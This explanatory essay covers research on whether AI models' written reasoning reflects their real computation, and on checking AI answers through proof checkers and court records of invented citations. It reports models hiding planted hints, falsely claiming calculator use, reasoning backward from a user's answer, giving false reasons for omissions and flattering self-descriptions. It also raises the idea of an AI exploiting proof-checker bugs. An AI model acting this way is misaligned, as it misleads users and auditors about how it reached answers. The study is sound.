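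How closely a model's written reasoning matches its internal computation can vary from one problem to the next. When Haiku needed the square root of 0.64, its internal activity included finding the square root of 64, in line with what it wrote. When it needed the cosine of 23,423, which it couldn't work out, it wrote that it had used a calculator. It had no calculator, and the researchers found no sign of a calculation, although their method could have missed one. In another version of the problem, the user said they had got 4 as the final result. The last step was to multiply the cosine by 5, so Haiku worked backwards from 4 and wrote that the cosine was 0.8. Its written steps led to 4 in the usual order and didn't show that it had started from the user's answer.

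### When the model settles on an answer

If a model's internal activity already points to the answer before it writes any reasoning, the written steps probably didn't produce that answer. *MicroLens* (2026) describes a tool that shows which word the activity at each token most strongly indicates. For one question with the answer "Canberra", a small Gemma model's later layers ranked that word first at the question mark, long before the model wrote "Australia" as a reasoning step.

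Arithmetic problems give a different result. *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026) stopped two small Qwen models after the first step of their reasoning and asked for the final answer. At that stage, the models could answer fewer than 5% of the problems they eventually solved.

Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, found a similar split in two much larger models. They trained a probe to predict the model's final answer from its internal activity partway through the reasoning. They also had another model read the same partial text and report whether it indicated an answer yet. They then compared how quickly the two became more accurate as the reasoning went on. A difference near zero means that the text revealed the answer about as fast as the model arrived at it:

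| Model | Mostly recall (MMLU) | Graduate-level science (GPQA) |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.417 | 0.012 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 0.435 | 0.227 |

On the recall questions, the probe was accurate almost from the start, while the text showed the answer only later. Stopping the model once the probe was confident saved up to 80% of the tokens with similar accuracy, compared with 30% on the science questions. So most of the reasoning on these recall questions wasn't needed to get the answer. It could still be a sound argument for that answer, but it is poor evidence of how the model found it.

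Boppana and colleagues found that backtracking and sudden realizations in the written reasoning occurred almost only in responses where the probe's confidence also shifted a lot, so a "Wait" in the text suggests that the model was unsure about the question. It doesn't show exactly where the model's answer changed, because they got mixed results on whether these passages and the shifts in confidence happened at the same moment.

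### Planted hints

Researchers usually test whether a model's reasoning is faithful by adding something to the prompt that changes the answer, then checking whether the reasoning mentions it. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) summarizes the early experiments. In 2023, Turpin and colleagues added misleading cues, such as an answer suggested by a supposed expert. The cues changed the models' answers, but the models didn't mention them in their explanations. In 2025, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic added six kinds of hints to multiple-choice questions. When a hint had influenced the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. Reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer than reasoning that mentioned it.

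Young repeated the experiment on 12 open-weight models with 498 questions. Each model answered every question once without a hint and once with each of six hints, all pointing to the same wrong option. Young counted a hint as influential if the model switched to that option, which happened 10,276 times with the five hints that added text to the prompt. Claude Sonnet 4 then judged whether the reasoning acknowledged relying on the hint:

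| Hint | Acknowledged |
|---|---|
| The model chose this option in an earlier conversation | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believes this is the answer | 53.9% |
| Data attached to the question lists this as the answer | 69.9% |
| The automated grader expects this answer | 77.7% |
| Someone obtained this answer through unauthorized access | 79.4% |

The average was 69.7%. Individual models ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and model size explained very little of the difference. QwQ scored 56.3% and Olmo 3.1 Think scored 81.0%, though both have 32 billion parameters.

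These higher rates don't show that models have become more open about hints. DeepSeek-R1 was in both studies, and its rate rose from 39% to 74.8%. Young attributes this to more explicit hints, possible changes to the model and a more lenient judge. The rate for the professor hint was 53.9% under one judging method and 97.3% under another, which accepted any mention of certain key phrases before turning to other judges. Much of that gap probably comes from reasoning that mentions the professor without admitting to following the professor's opinion.

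Models may also be less likely to mention helpful hints than harmful ones. Young cites a study by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints on logic puzzles but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. If this pattern holds more widely, a correct answer could depend on something in the prompt more than its tidy reasoning shows.

Commercial chatbots have the same problem. *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026) added wrong hints to medical questions. Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini gave the hinted answer 74 to 85% of the time, and their accuracy fell by 65 to 74 percentage points. Claude mentioned the hint in 51% of cases, while ChatGPT and Gemini almost never did.

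*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that leaving out a hint doesn't by itself make the written reasoning unfaithful, because nobody should expect a list of steps to capture all of a model's internal computation. That is a fair objection to calling the whole explanation false. But if a hint changed a diagnosis, a doctor who wants to know why it changed still needs the explanation to mention the hint.

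### Tasks that require written steps

The most important reply to the hint experiments is *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025), by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. A model can use a hint such as "the answer is A" without writing out any reasoning, so it doesn't need to mention the hint. METR tested what happens when the hint is harder to use.

METR gave Claude and Qwen models math problems that they had failed in all ten attempts. The answers were whole numbers and the problems were not multiple choice, so a lucky guess was unlikely. Each prompt contained one of 131 clues to the answer. Some clues stated it outright, while others hid it in a calculation or a riddle. In one, two colleagues discuss a brainteaser about a donkey eating pasta, and the answer to the math problem is the brainteaser's solution plus 4. METR classed a clue as requiring written reasoning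 if the model, when answering without any, gave the clue's solution a probability of 1% or less.

With such clues, METR found only three runs out of 21,272 in which the reasoning plausibly neither showed the main steps nor mentioned the clue. This standard is looser than the one in the hint experiments. Suppose the clue is "7 + 8 × 2" and the model writes that it saw in a dream that it should multiply 8 by 2, then adds 7 and answers 23. The model made up the dream, but its reasoning is faithful by METR's looser standard because it shows the calculation. Models often failed the stricter standard of mentioning the clue, even with hard clues.

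METR also tested whether OpenAI's o3 could detect the use of a clue from the problem, the reasoning and the answer, without seeing the clue itself. It caught 99.3% of the runs that used a clue and wrongly flagged 3.8% of those that didn't. The detection rate stayed at about 99% on average even for the easiest clues, which models often didn't mention. Reasoning that reaches the answer to a very hard problem without solving it looks suspicious, whatever the model writes about where the answer came from.

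The false alarms would matter more in ordinary use. If only 100 of 10,000 answers relied on a clue, the detector would flag about 99 of them and 376 of the other 9,900, so about four in five flags would be wrong. METR also used an unnatural prompt to make the models rely on the clues, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet ignored many of them more than 85% of the time. METR's models are more than a year old, and others could learn to hide their reasoning better. Still, the result suggests a useful rule for auditors, that written steps are likely to reveal more when a problem is harder to solve without them.

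### Explanations after the answer

A direct way to show that reasoning affects an answer is to change the reasoning. Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, asked three models for lists such as the five greatest scientists of the 20th century. Einstein appeared in more than 99% of the lists. The researchers then inserted a sentence at the start of the model's reasoning that ruled out Einstein, either for a hostile reason ("I hate human") or for a plausible one, such as the use of his name in pseudoscience. Afterwards they asked why the list didn't include him. Across 50 such requests, the results were:

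| Model | Hostile reason: item still listed | Hostile reason: influence disclosed | Plausible reason: item still listed | Plausible reason: influence disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 26.4% | 5.1% | 43.6% | 35.3% |
| Qwen3-235B | 8.1% | 17.9% | 7.1% | 70.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 7.8% | 1.0% | 13.9% | 14.2% |

The inserted sentences clearly changed the answers, but the models usually gave other reasons for the omission, such as wanting a variety of fields. The disclosure rates may be a little too low, especially for DeepSeek-R1, because the researchers asked the question after every run, including runs where the item was still on the list. Even so, the reasoning text was a much better record of why Einstein was missing than the explanation the models gave when asked.

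Many products show users only a summary of the model's written reasoning. Hao and colleagues left out closed models because their full reasoning isn't public. A summary may omit the sentence that explains an answer, and readers can't check whether it has. The final answer is an even poorer substitute for the full reasoning. In Young's experiment, a keyword search found signs of the hint in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93.0% and zero. METR's detector used the full reasoning, so its success rate may not apply to summaries. Auditors should therefore ask the company for the full text.

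### Do explanations predict behavior?

Hint experiments become less useful as models learn to ignore hints. Newer models still follow some hints, but wrong ones now change fewer of Claude's answers. Anthropic wrote in the model card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 that it had no viable dedicated test of faithfulness. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) quote this in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* and propose a test that doesn't depend on misleading a model. A faithful explanation should help someone predict what the model will do in a similar case.

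Suppose a model predicts that a patient has heart disease and explains why. A second model then has to guess the first model's prediction for a patient who differs in one or two respects, such as age. It guesses once without the explanation and once with it. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation provides:

gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

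If the second model is right 70% of the time without explanations and 79% with them, the gain is 0.09 ÷ 0.30, or 30%.

Across 18 models and 7,000 pairs of cases, the gains ranged from 11% to 37%. A model's own explanations were also more useful than other models' explanations of the same answer, even when those models were stronger. This suggests that a model's explanations draw on some information about the model's criteria that outsiders lack. The researchers reached the same conclusion when they used the chain of thought instead of the explanation meant for users.

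But 5–15% of explanations were highly misleading, meaning that all five models making predictions got the next case wrong. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car continue into four men instead of swerving into four women, and explained that it preferred not to intervene when the numbers were equal. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve, which again killed the men.

### Descriptions of general tendencies

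Users also ask models how they behave in general, for example whether they would drop a correct answer under pressure. *Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) compared models' answers to such questions with their measured behavior. It tested 12 model versions from six companies on nine sets of tasks covering sycophancy, bias, lying, cheating and other behavior. In the sycophancy test, each model estimated how often it would abandon correct answers in different school and university subjects.

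They then calculated the correlation between the estimates and the measured rates, where 1 would be a perfect match in pattern and 0 none:

| Basis for the prediction | Correlation |
|---|---|
| The model's description of itself | 0.04 |
| The same question about capable AI agents in general | 0.16 |
| The model's prediction for itself after reading the exact test questions | 0.24 |
| Its prediction for AI agents in general after reading them | 0.28 |
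| Other models' predictions for themselves after reading them | 0.35 |
| Other models' measured behavior | 0.53 |

A model's answers about itself were no more informative about its behavior than its answers about AI in general or other models' answers about themselves. Asking about the model itself mainly made the answers more flattering. Models estimated their own rates of harmful behavior at 15 percentage points below those of AI agents in general. Llama 3.3 70B, for example, predicted that it would never give in to pushback in any subject. Larger and newer models were not detectably better at describing themselves.

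This result may not conflict with the finding by Mayne and colleagues that models have useful information about themselves, because the two studies tested different things. An explanation of one decision can draw on the computation that produced it, but a tendency, such as how often a model gives in on law questions, depends on behavior across many conversations. Blandfort and Pawar suggest that no single computation contains such a tendency. They also note that their tests were public and that some of the safest models misbehaved too rarely to measure.

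Training can improve some self-descriptions. *Self-Interpretability* (2025) trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini to report how much weight they gave to different factors in a decision. The correlation between reported and actual weights rose from about 0.5 to 0.75. Blandfort and Pawar also got narrow improvements by training models on records of their own behavior. But this training changed the models' behavior, so their descriptions partly reflected how they had behaved before it.

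### Evidence of introspection

Introspection requires more than a useful explanation. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) sets four conditions for it. A model's report of its internal state must be accurate, and it must change if that state changes. The model must not have inferred the state by reading its own earlier output. It must also represent the fact that it is in that state, instead of just turning the state into words.

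To test this, Lindsey recorded a model's internal activity on text in capital letters, subtracted its activity on similar text without them, and added the difference to the model's activity in an unrelated conversation. Before it had written anything that could have revealed the concept, Claude Opus 4.1 reported an injected thought that seemed related to loudness or shouting. With the best settings, Opus 4 and 4.1 detected and named injected concepts about 20% of the time. Lindsey stresses that models usually fail and may invent further details about the experience. The experiments also provide only indirect evidence for the fourth condition.

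*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) later found the same ability in open-weight models, which detected injected concepts at modest rates and, in the main tests, never reported one when the researchers had injected nothing. Post-training seems to create the ability. The base version of Gemma 3 27B reported a concept about 40% of the time, whether or not the researchers had injected one. In Olmo 3.1 32B, real detection first appeared after preference training with DPO.

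Post-training may also hide part of the ability by teaching models to deny having thoughts. When the researchers removed the direction in Gemma's activity associated with refusals, detection rose from 10.8% to 63.8% and false reports from zero to 7.3%. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) also concludes that such reports draw on the model's internal state, not only on the visible text.

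In these experiments, the researchers could check each report because they had inserted the concept themselves. An auditor usually has no known answer to check a report against. Noticing one strong, artificial signal is also much easier than reporting the many small computations behind an ordinary answer, which Claude couldn't do correctly even for 36 + 59.

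## When can an answer be checked without knowing how it was made?

Claude gave a false account of how it added 36 and 59, but anyone can confirm that the sum is 95. Finding two whole numbers greater than 1 that multiply to 8,633 takes a lot of trial and error by hand. But if a model answers "89 and 97", one multiplication shows that it is right, whether the model calculated the numbers, remembered them or guessed.

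Auditing the process means establishing an answer's source, the steps that produced it, its confidence level and whether it can be reproduced. Checking the product means using evidence that doesn't depend on the model to establish whether the answer is correct. A product check needs no access to parameters, training data or logs, so it works just as well on a closed model. The effort it takes varies enormously with the kind of answer.

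### The cost of an independent check

These kinds of answer run roughly from the cheapest to check to the most expensive:

| Answer | How to check it | What the check can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Formal proof | Run a proof checker | A formal statement that doesn't match the question |
| Code with tests | Run the tests | Errors on inputs that no test covers |
| Quotation or citation | Find the source and read the passage | Other sources that disagree |
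| Summary of a long document | Read the document | Points the reader also overlooks |
| Forecast or advice | Wait for the outcome | What would have happened otherwise |

Tests are easy to run, but they cover only some inputs. A program that treats every year divisible by 4 as a leap year passes tests on 2000, 2023 and 2024. It gets 1900 wrong, because a century year is a leap year only if it is divisible by 400. If the same model wrote the program and the tests, it may have overlooked this rule in both.

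Citations take longer to check because, as the HalluHard results showed, a real source may not support the claim. Summaries are even harder to check because they can leave things out. A reader can compare each sentence of a summary with the original, but this doesn't check for omissions. If a summary of a 200-page contract doesn't mention the penalty for ending it early, the reader has to go through the contract to find it.

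A single outcome is weak evidence of a forecast's quality. If a model gives a company a 70% chance of surviving the year and the company fails, the forecast may still have been reasonable. Testing such forecasts requires many similar ones, like the 87 conjectures that Khaitan and colleagues used. Advice is even harder to check, because someone who chooses one job over another on a chatbot's advice never learns how the other job would have turned out.

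How easily an answer can be checked depends as much on its form as on its subject. A mathematical proof written in ordinary prose would be much lower in the table, because an expert has to read it line by line and may miss a gap.

### Machine-checked proofs

Lean, the best-known proof checker, began in 2013 as a Microsoft project for proving that code is correct. Every step of a proof in Lean has to follow, by fixed rules, from a definition, an earlier result or an axiom (a basic assumption). A proof that the sum of two even numbers is even goes like this:

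1. The number a is even, so a = 2m for some whole number m.
2. The number b is even, so b = 2n for some whole number n.
3. Therefore a + b = 2m + 2n.
4. This equals 2(m + n), which is even by definition.

A small program called the kernel checks each step and rejects the proof if any step doesn't follow. It applies the same rules to every proof, so the author's reliability doesn't matter. Hartnett writes in *How Terry Tao Became an Evangelist for AI in Math* that people can also break a large problem into pieces, solve them separately and combine the results, confident that every piece is correct.

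AI has produced proofs that nobody could realistically check by reading. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 372 mathematical results, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson explains in *The Mathocalypse* (2026) that the conjecture implies that, for many optimization problems, even slightly improving on a standard method of approximation is as hard as a large class of notoriously difficult problems. The proof has a Lean version.

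On 20 November, Levent Alpöge announced that Anthropic models had proved the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis, which extends an 1859 conjecture about how closely the number of primes follows a simple estimate. The Lean proof is 17.4 million lines long, according to Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*. Reading it at 1,000 lines an hour, eight hours a day, would take 2,175 days.

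Lean's kernel checks that a proof proves its formal statement, but people still have to check that the statement means what they think it means. For the natural numbers (0, 1, 2 and so on), Lean defines subtraction so that it never goes below zero, so 0 − 1 equals 0. Lean therefore accepts a proof that some natural number n equals n − 1, using n = 0, even though this is false in ordinary arithmetic. The proof is valid, but the statement means something different from what most readers would expect.

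A person who knows the subject therefore has to read the final statement and the definitions it relies on, which are usually much shorter than the proof. This matters more as models take over translating ordinary mathematics into formal language, a change that Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* covered in November 2026. If a model mistranslates the question, the kernel can't detect the error. An auditor should also have Lean list the axioms behind the proof, because a proof that assumes the conjecture as an axiom would pass the kernel's check.

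The checker can have faults too. Aaronson notes that bugs in the kernel once allowed proofs that 0 = 1, and thinks a sufficiently motivated AI could almost certainly exploit such flaws to prove something false. Using a second checker written by other people reduces this risk. Still, by 20 November, nobody had needed to retract an AI result with a Lean certificate, though mathematicians had retracted several without one.

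Anyone with the files and the right version of Lean can repeat the check years later. The version matters because a new one can break proofs written for an old one. The check doesn't require the model that found the proof, so an auditor can still run it after a company retires that model.

### Correct but not understood

The steps in a Lean proof show why the theorem is true, but they needn't resemble the way the model found the proof, and they may not help people understand the theorem. When OpenAI released its 372 results, Aaronson wrote that humans had apparently understood almost none of the proofs. Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked for years toward proving the Unique Games Conjecture, found the written paper impossible to read without AI help. She asked OpenAI's Astra what one component of the proof was supposed to do, and it answered by combining claims from all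 over the paper.

The kernel has checked the theorem but not Astra's explanation of it. The explanation is an ordinary model answer, so a mathematician who relies on it has to check its claims one at a time.

A month earlier, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honors in mathematics, had objected to how AI companies use famous problems as tests of ability. In their declaration, which Terence Tao published in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026), they accept that models can now solve major open problems. According to a Chinese news report, 第一财经's *25位菲尔兹奖得主联合警告* (2026), they argue that solving problems is only a tool and a proxy for the main goal, conceptual understanding. In the past, the solution to a famous problem usually brought new ideas, which mathematicians simplified over years or decades until students could learn them, and confirming that an answer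 is true doesn't supply those ideas.

The argument builds on a view that Collas (2026) quotes from the mathematician William Thurston, who wrote in 1994 that what mathematicians produce is human understanding.

Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, replied that the objections won't hold up over time. In Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026), he points out that the proof of the classification of finite simple groups already fills thousands of pages, more than any one mathematician can fully absorb. People may need to work together to interpret an AI proof, as they did with that one.

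Nguyen may be right that understanding will follow. Until it does, readers can rely on a checked proof to know that the theorem is true, but they can't adapt its method to another problem.

### Invented cases in court

A lawyer can find out in a minute or two whether a court case exists, yet many have filed briefs that cite invented ones. The first prominent example was *Mata v. Avianca*, a 2023 lawsuit in New York in which a brief written with ChatGPT cited seven cases that didn't exist. In *Fletcher v. Experian Information Solutions*, Chief Judge Elrod (2026) describes one of them, "Varghese v. China Southern Airlines". Its reference number led to a different case, and the brief listed a real judge among those who had supposedly decided it. The *Mata* court imposed a $5,000 penalty, according to Vaquill (2026), a legal data company.

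The programmer Simon Willison hoped at the time that the story would spread widely enough to deter other lawyers from making the same mistake. Two years later, in *AI Hallucination Cases*, Willison (2025) called this assumption naive.

Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, keeps a public database of such cases, *AI Hallucination Cases*. It generally includes only decisions in which a court found or implied that somebody had relied on hallucinated material. By 23 November 2026 it held 2,334 cases, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026). Of the 1,492 American entries that Vaquill reviewed in October, 885 involved people representing themselves and 587 involved lawyers.

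In February, Elrod wrote that the problem was getting worse. The number of cases has since fallen from 462 in the first quarter of 2026 to 435 in the second and 376 in the third, with 117 so far in the fourth. Charlotin told Robert that the drop was largely due to better models and tools, which fits the decline in invented references elsewhere.

Part of the drop may come from delays in finding cases. The database grew by 150 entries between 10 October and 23 November, but had only 117 for the whole fourth quarter. At least 33 of the new entries must therefore belong to earlier quarters, and the recent figures will probably rise. We also can't tell from the database how often filings contain invented cases, because nobody knows how many of them courts missed.

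An invented case can get past several people. In a 2026 order, *LNU v. Blanche*, the Ninth Circuit, a US federal appeals court, disciplined two immigration lawyers over a brief with two nonexistent cases and two quotations that don't appear in the decisions cited. Unlicensed law graduates had drafted the brief, and the lawyers told the court that they did not normally check the citations in such drafts. The government's lawyers had good reason to look for weaknesses, but they didn't point out the invented cases in their reply.

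One of the two lawyers noticed the invented cases while preparing for the hearing. They then called these typing errors and offered two real cases with similar names instead. The judges read the real cases and found that they didn't support the points in the brief. They fined each lawyer $2,500 and suspended both from practicing before the court for six months, adding that an honest admission at the start might have earned a lighter penalty.

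The court had granted the lawyers' clients their petition seven months earlier, so the brief had argued for the right outcome even though it cited invented authorities. One of the misplaced quotations was also genuine, but it came from a different case.

### Rules for the product

The Ninth Circuit's judges wrote that a lawyer breaks the rules by signing and filing a false citation, whether it came from a model or a person. They didn't punish the lawyers for using AI. The lawyer who signs a brief has to read every case it cites. The rule against false citations applies to the brief itself, so a court can enforce it without finding out how anyone wrote the brief.

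Other courts have considered rules about how filings are made. Elrod recounts that the Fifth Circuit, another federal appeals court, proposed that filers certify either that they hadn't used generative AI or that a person had checked its output. The court dropped the idea because existing rules already required accurate filings. A more recent rule in one US state also concerns the filing itself. According to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations*, filers there have to verify that the authorities they cite exist and are cited accurately.

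The *Fletcher* case shows that an answer can be much easier to check than to trace to its source. The Fifth Circuit listed 16 invented quotations and five other serious misstatements in one brief. A judge or clerk can identify an invented quotation by searching the cited case for the words. The court then tried to find out where the quotations had come from. The lawyer blamed summaries on public legal websites, so the judges went to the sites that offer summaries and looked up every case she had cited. They found none of the false quotations there, and despite what they called tremendous effort, they never located the summaries she had blamed. They concluded that she had used AI for much or all of the brief, but they couldn't establish which product had written the quotations.

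### What people fail to notice

The court records show that people miss false answers, but not how often, because they omit invented cases that lawyers caught before filing and those that nobody ever caught. To measure a detection rate, researchers would have to give people answers with known errors and count how many of the errors they find.

The records are more informative about which errors get through. The "Varghese" case came with a court, a reference number and a real judge. Such details make a citation look already checked, and a model produces them as easily as any other text. Elrod adds that the problem is now often false quotations or statements of law attributed to real cases, which are harder to recognize than fake cases.

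The Ninth Circuit's judges also warn that inaccuracies about real cases may be more dangerous than invented ones. Some of these inaccuracies are hard to distinguish from poor legal reasoning. Following Magesh and colleagues, the judges reject any definition of hallucination that covers only invented sources. Under such a definition, a tool that answered every question with a link to *Brown v. Board of Education*, the 1954 ruling on school segregation, would never hallucinate.

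Their own order appears to contain an inaccuracy of this kind. It cites Magesh and colleagues for error rates of 17% for Westlaw's legal research tool and 33% for Lexis's, but they found roughly the reverse. The study is real and contains both numbers, so a reader would notice the mistake only by opening it and checking which tool each number belongs to. There is no sign that AI was involved, since people make such mistakes too, and careful readers miss them.

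Having an opponent in court doesn't guarantee that citations get checked. The law firm Steptoe reports that in *Withers v. City of Aberdeen*, a dispute over legal fees, both sides filed briefs with citations invented by AI. The judge removed all four lawyers from the case in June 2026. A Guardian report quoted in the blog post *AI ‘hallucinations’ in court?* (2026) describes a senior English prosecutor who also cited a nonexistent precedent, apparently taken from an AI response to an internet search.

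Consultants have had similar trouble with reports for paying clients. In 2025, Deloitte Australia refunded part of its fee for a government report that contained invented references. *A major KPMG report on AI was found to be chock-full of...AI hallucinations* (Hale, June 2026) describes another case.

Yin found that nonexistent references were especially common in scientific papers by small teams and early-career researchers. This may be partly because small teams have fewer people to read a draft, but they may also use AI differently.

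### When checking takes longer than the work

Checking every claim can cost more time than the model saved. The time needed with a model is:

total time = d + n × c + n × f × r

Here d is the time to get and read a draft, n is the number of claims, c is the time to check each claim, f is the fraction of claims that are false, and r is the time to replace a false one. Using the model saves time only if the total is less than the time the task would take without it.

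Suppose a lawyer needs six hours, or 360 minutes, to write a memo with 30 citations. With a model, the draft takes 10 minutes and each false citation takes 25 minutes to replace. The total in minutes depends on how long each check takes and how many citations are false:

| Time to check one citation | 10% false | 20% false |
|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 235 | 310 |
| 8 minutes | 325 | 400 |
| 12 minutes | 445 | 520 |

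If 10% of the citations are false, the model saves time as long as each check takes less than about nine minutes. If 20% are false, the limit is just under seven minutes. Confirming that a case exists takes much less time than that, but reading enough of it to know whether it supports the memo may take more. These numbers are made up, and a fair comparison would also count the mistakes the lawyer makes when working alone. With a proof checker or a good set of tests, c is close to zero, and even a model that is usually wrong can save time.

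The same calculation shows why people skip the check. If checking takes eight minutes per citation and 10% of the citations are false, the lawyer spends 10 minutes on the draft and 315 on checking and repairs. Filing the draft unchecked saves the lawyer more than five hours, and someone else may have to deal with the errors. In one New York case, a federal judge ordered a lawyer who had filed false AI citations to pay nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who uncovered them, according to Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K*.

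A compromise is to check a sample, but small samples miss a lot. If 3 of the 30 citations are false and the lawyer checks 10 at random, the chance of finding none of the false ones is:

(20 × 19 × 18) ÷ (30 × 29 × 28) = 0.28

If three of a memo's 30 citations are false, checking 10 at random will miss all three more than a quarter of the time. Checking 20 would cut that chance to 3% but take twice as long. A lawyer can do better by first confirming that all 30 cases exist, which is quick, and then reading the ones the argument depends on.
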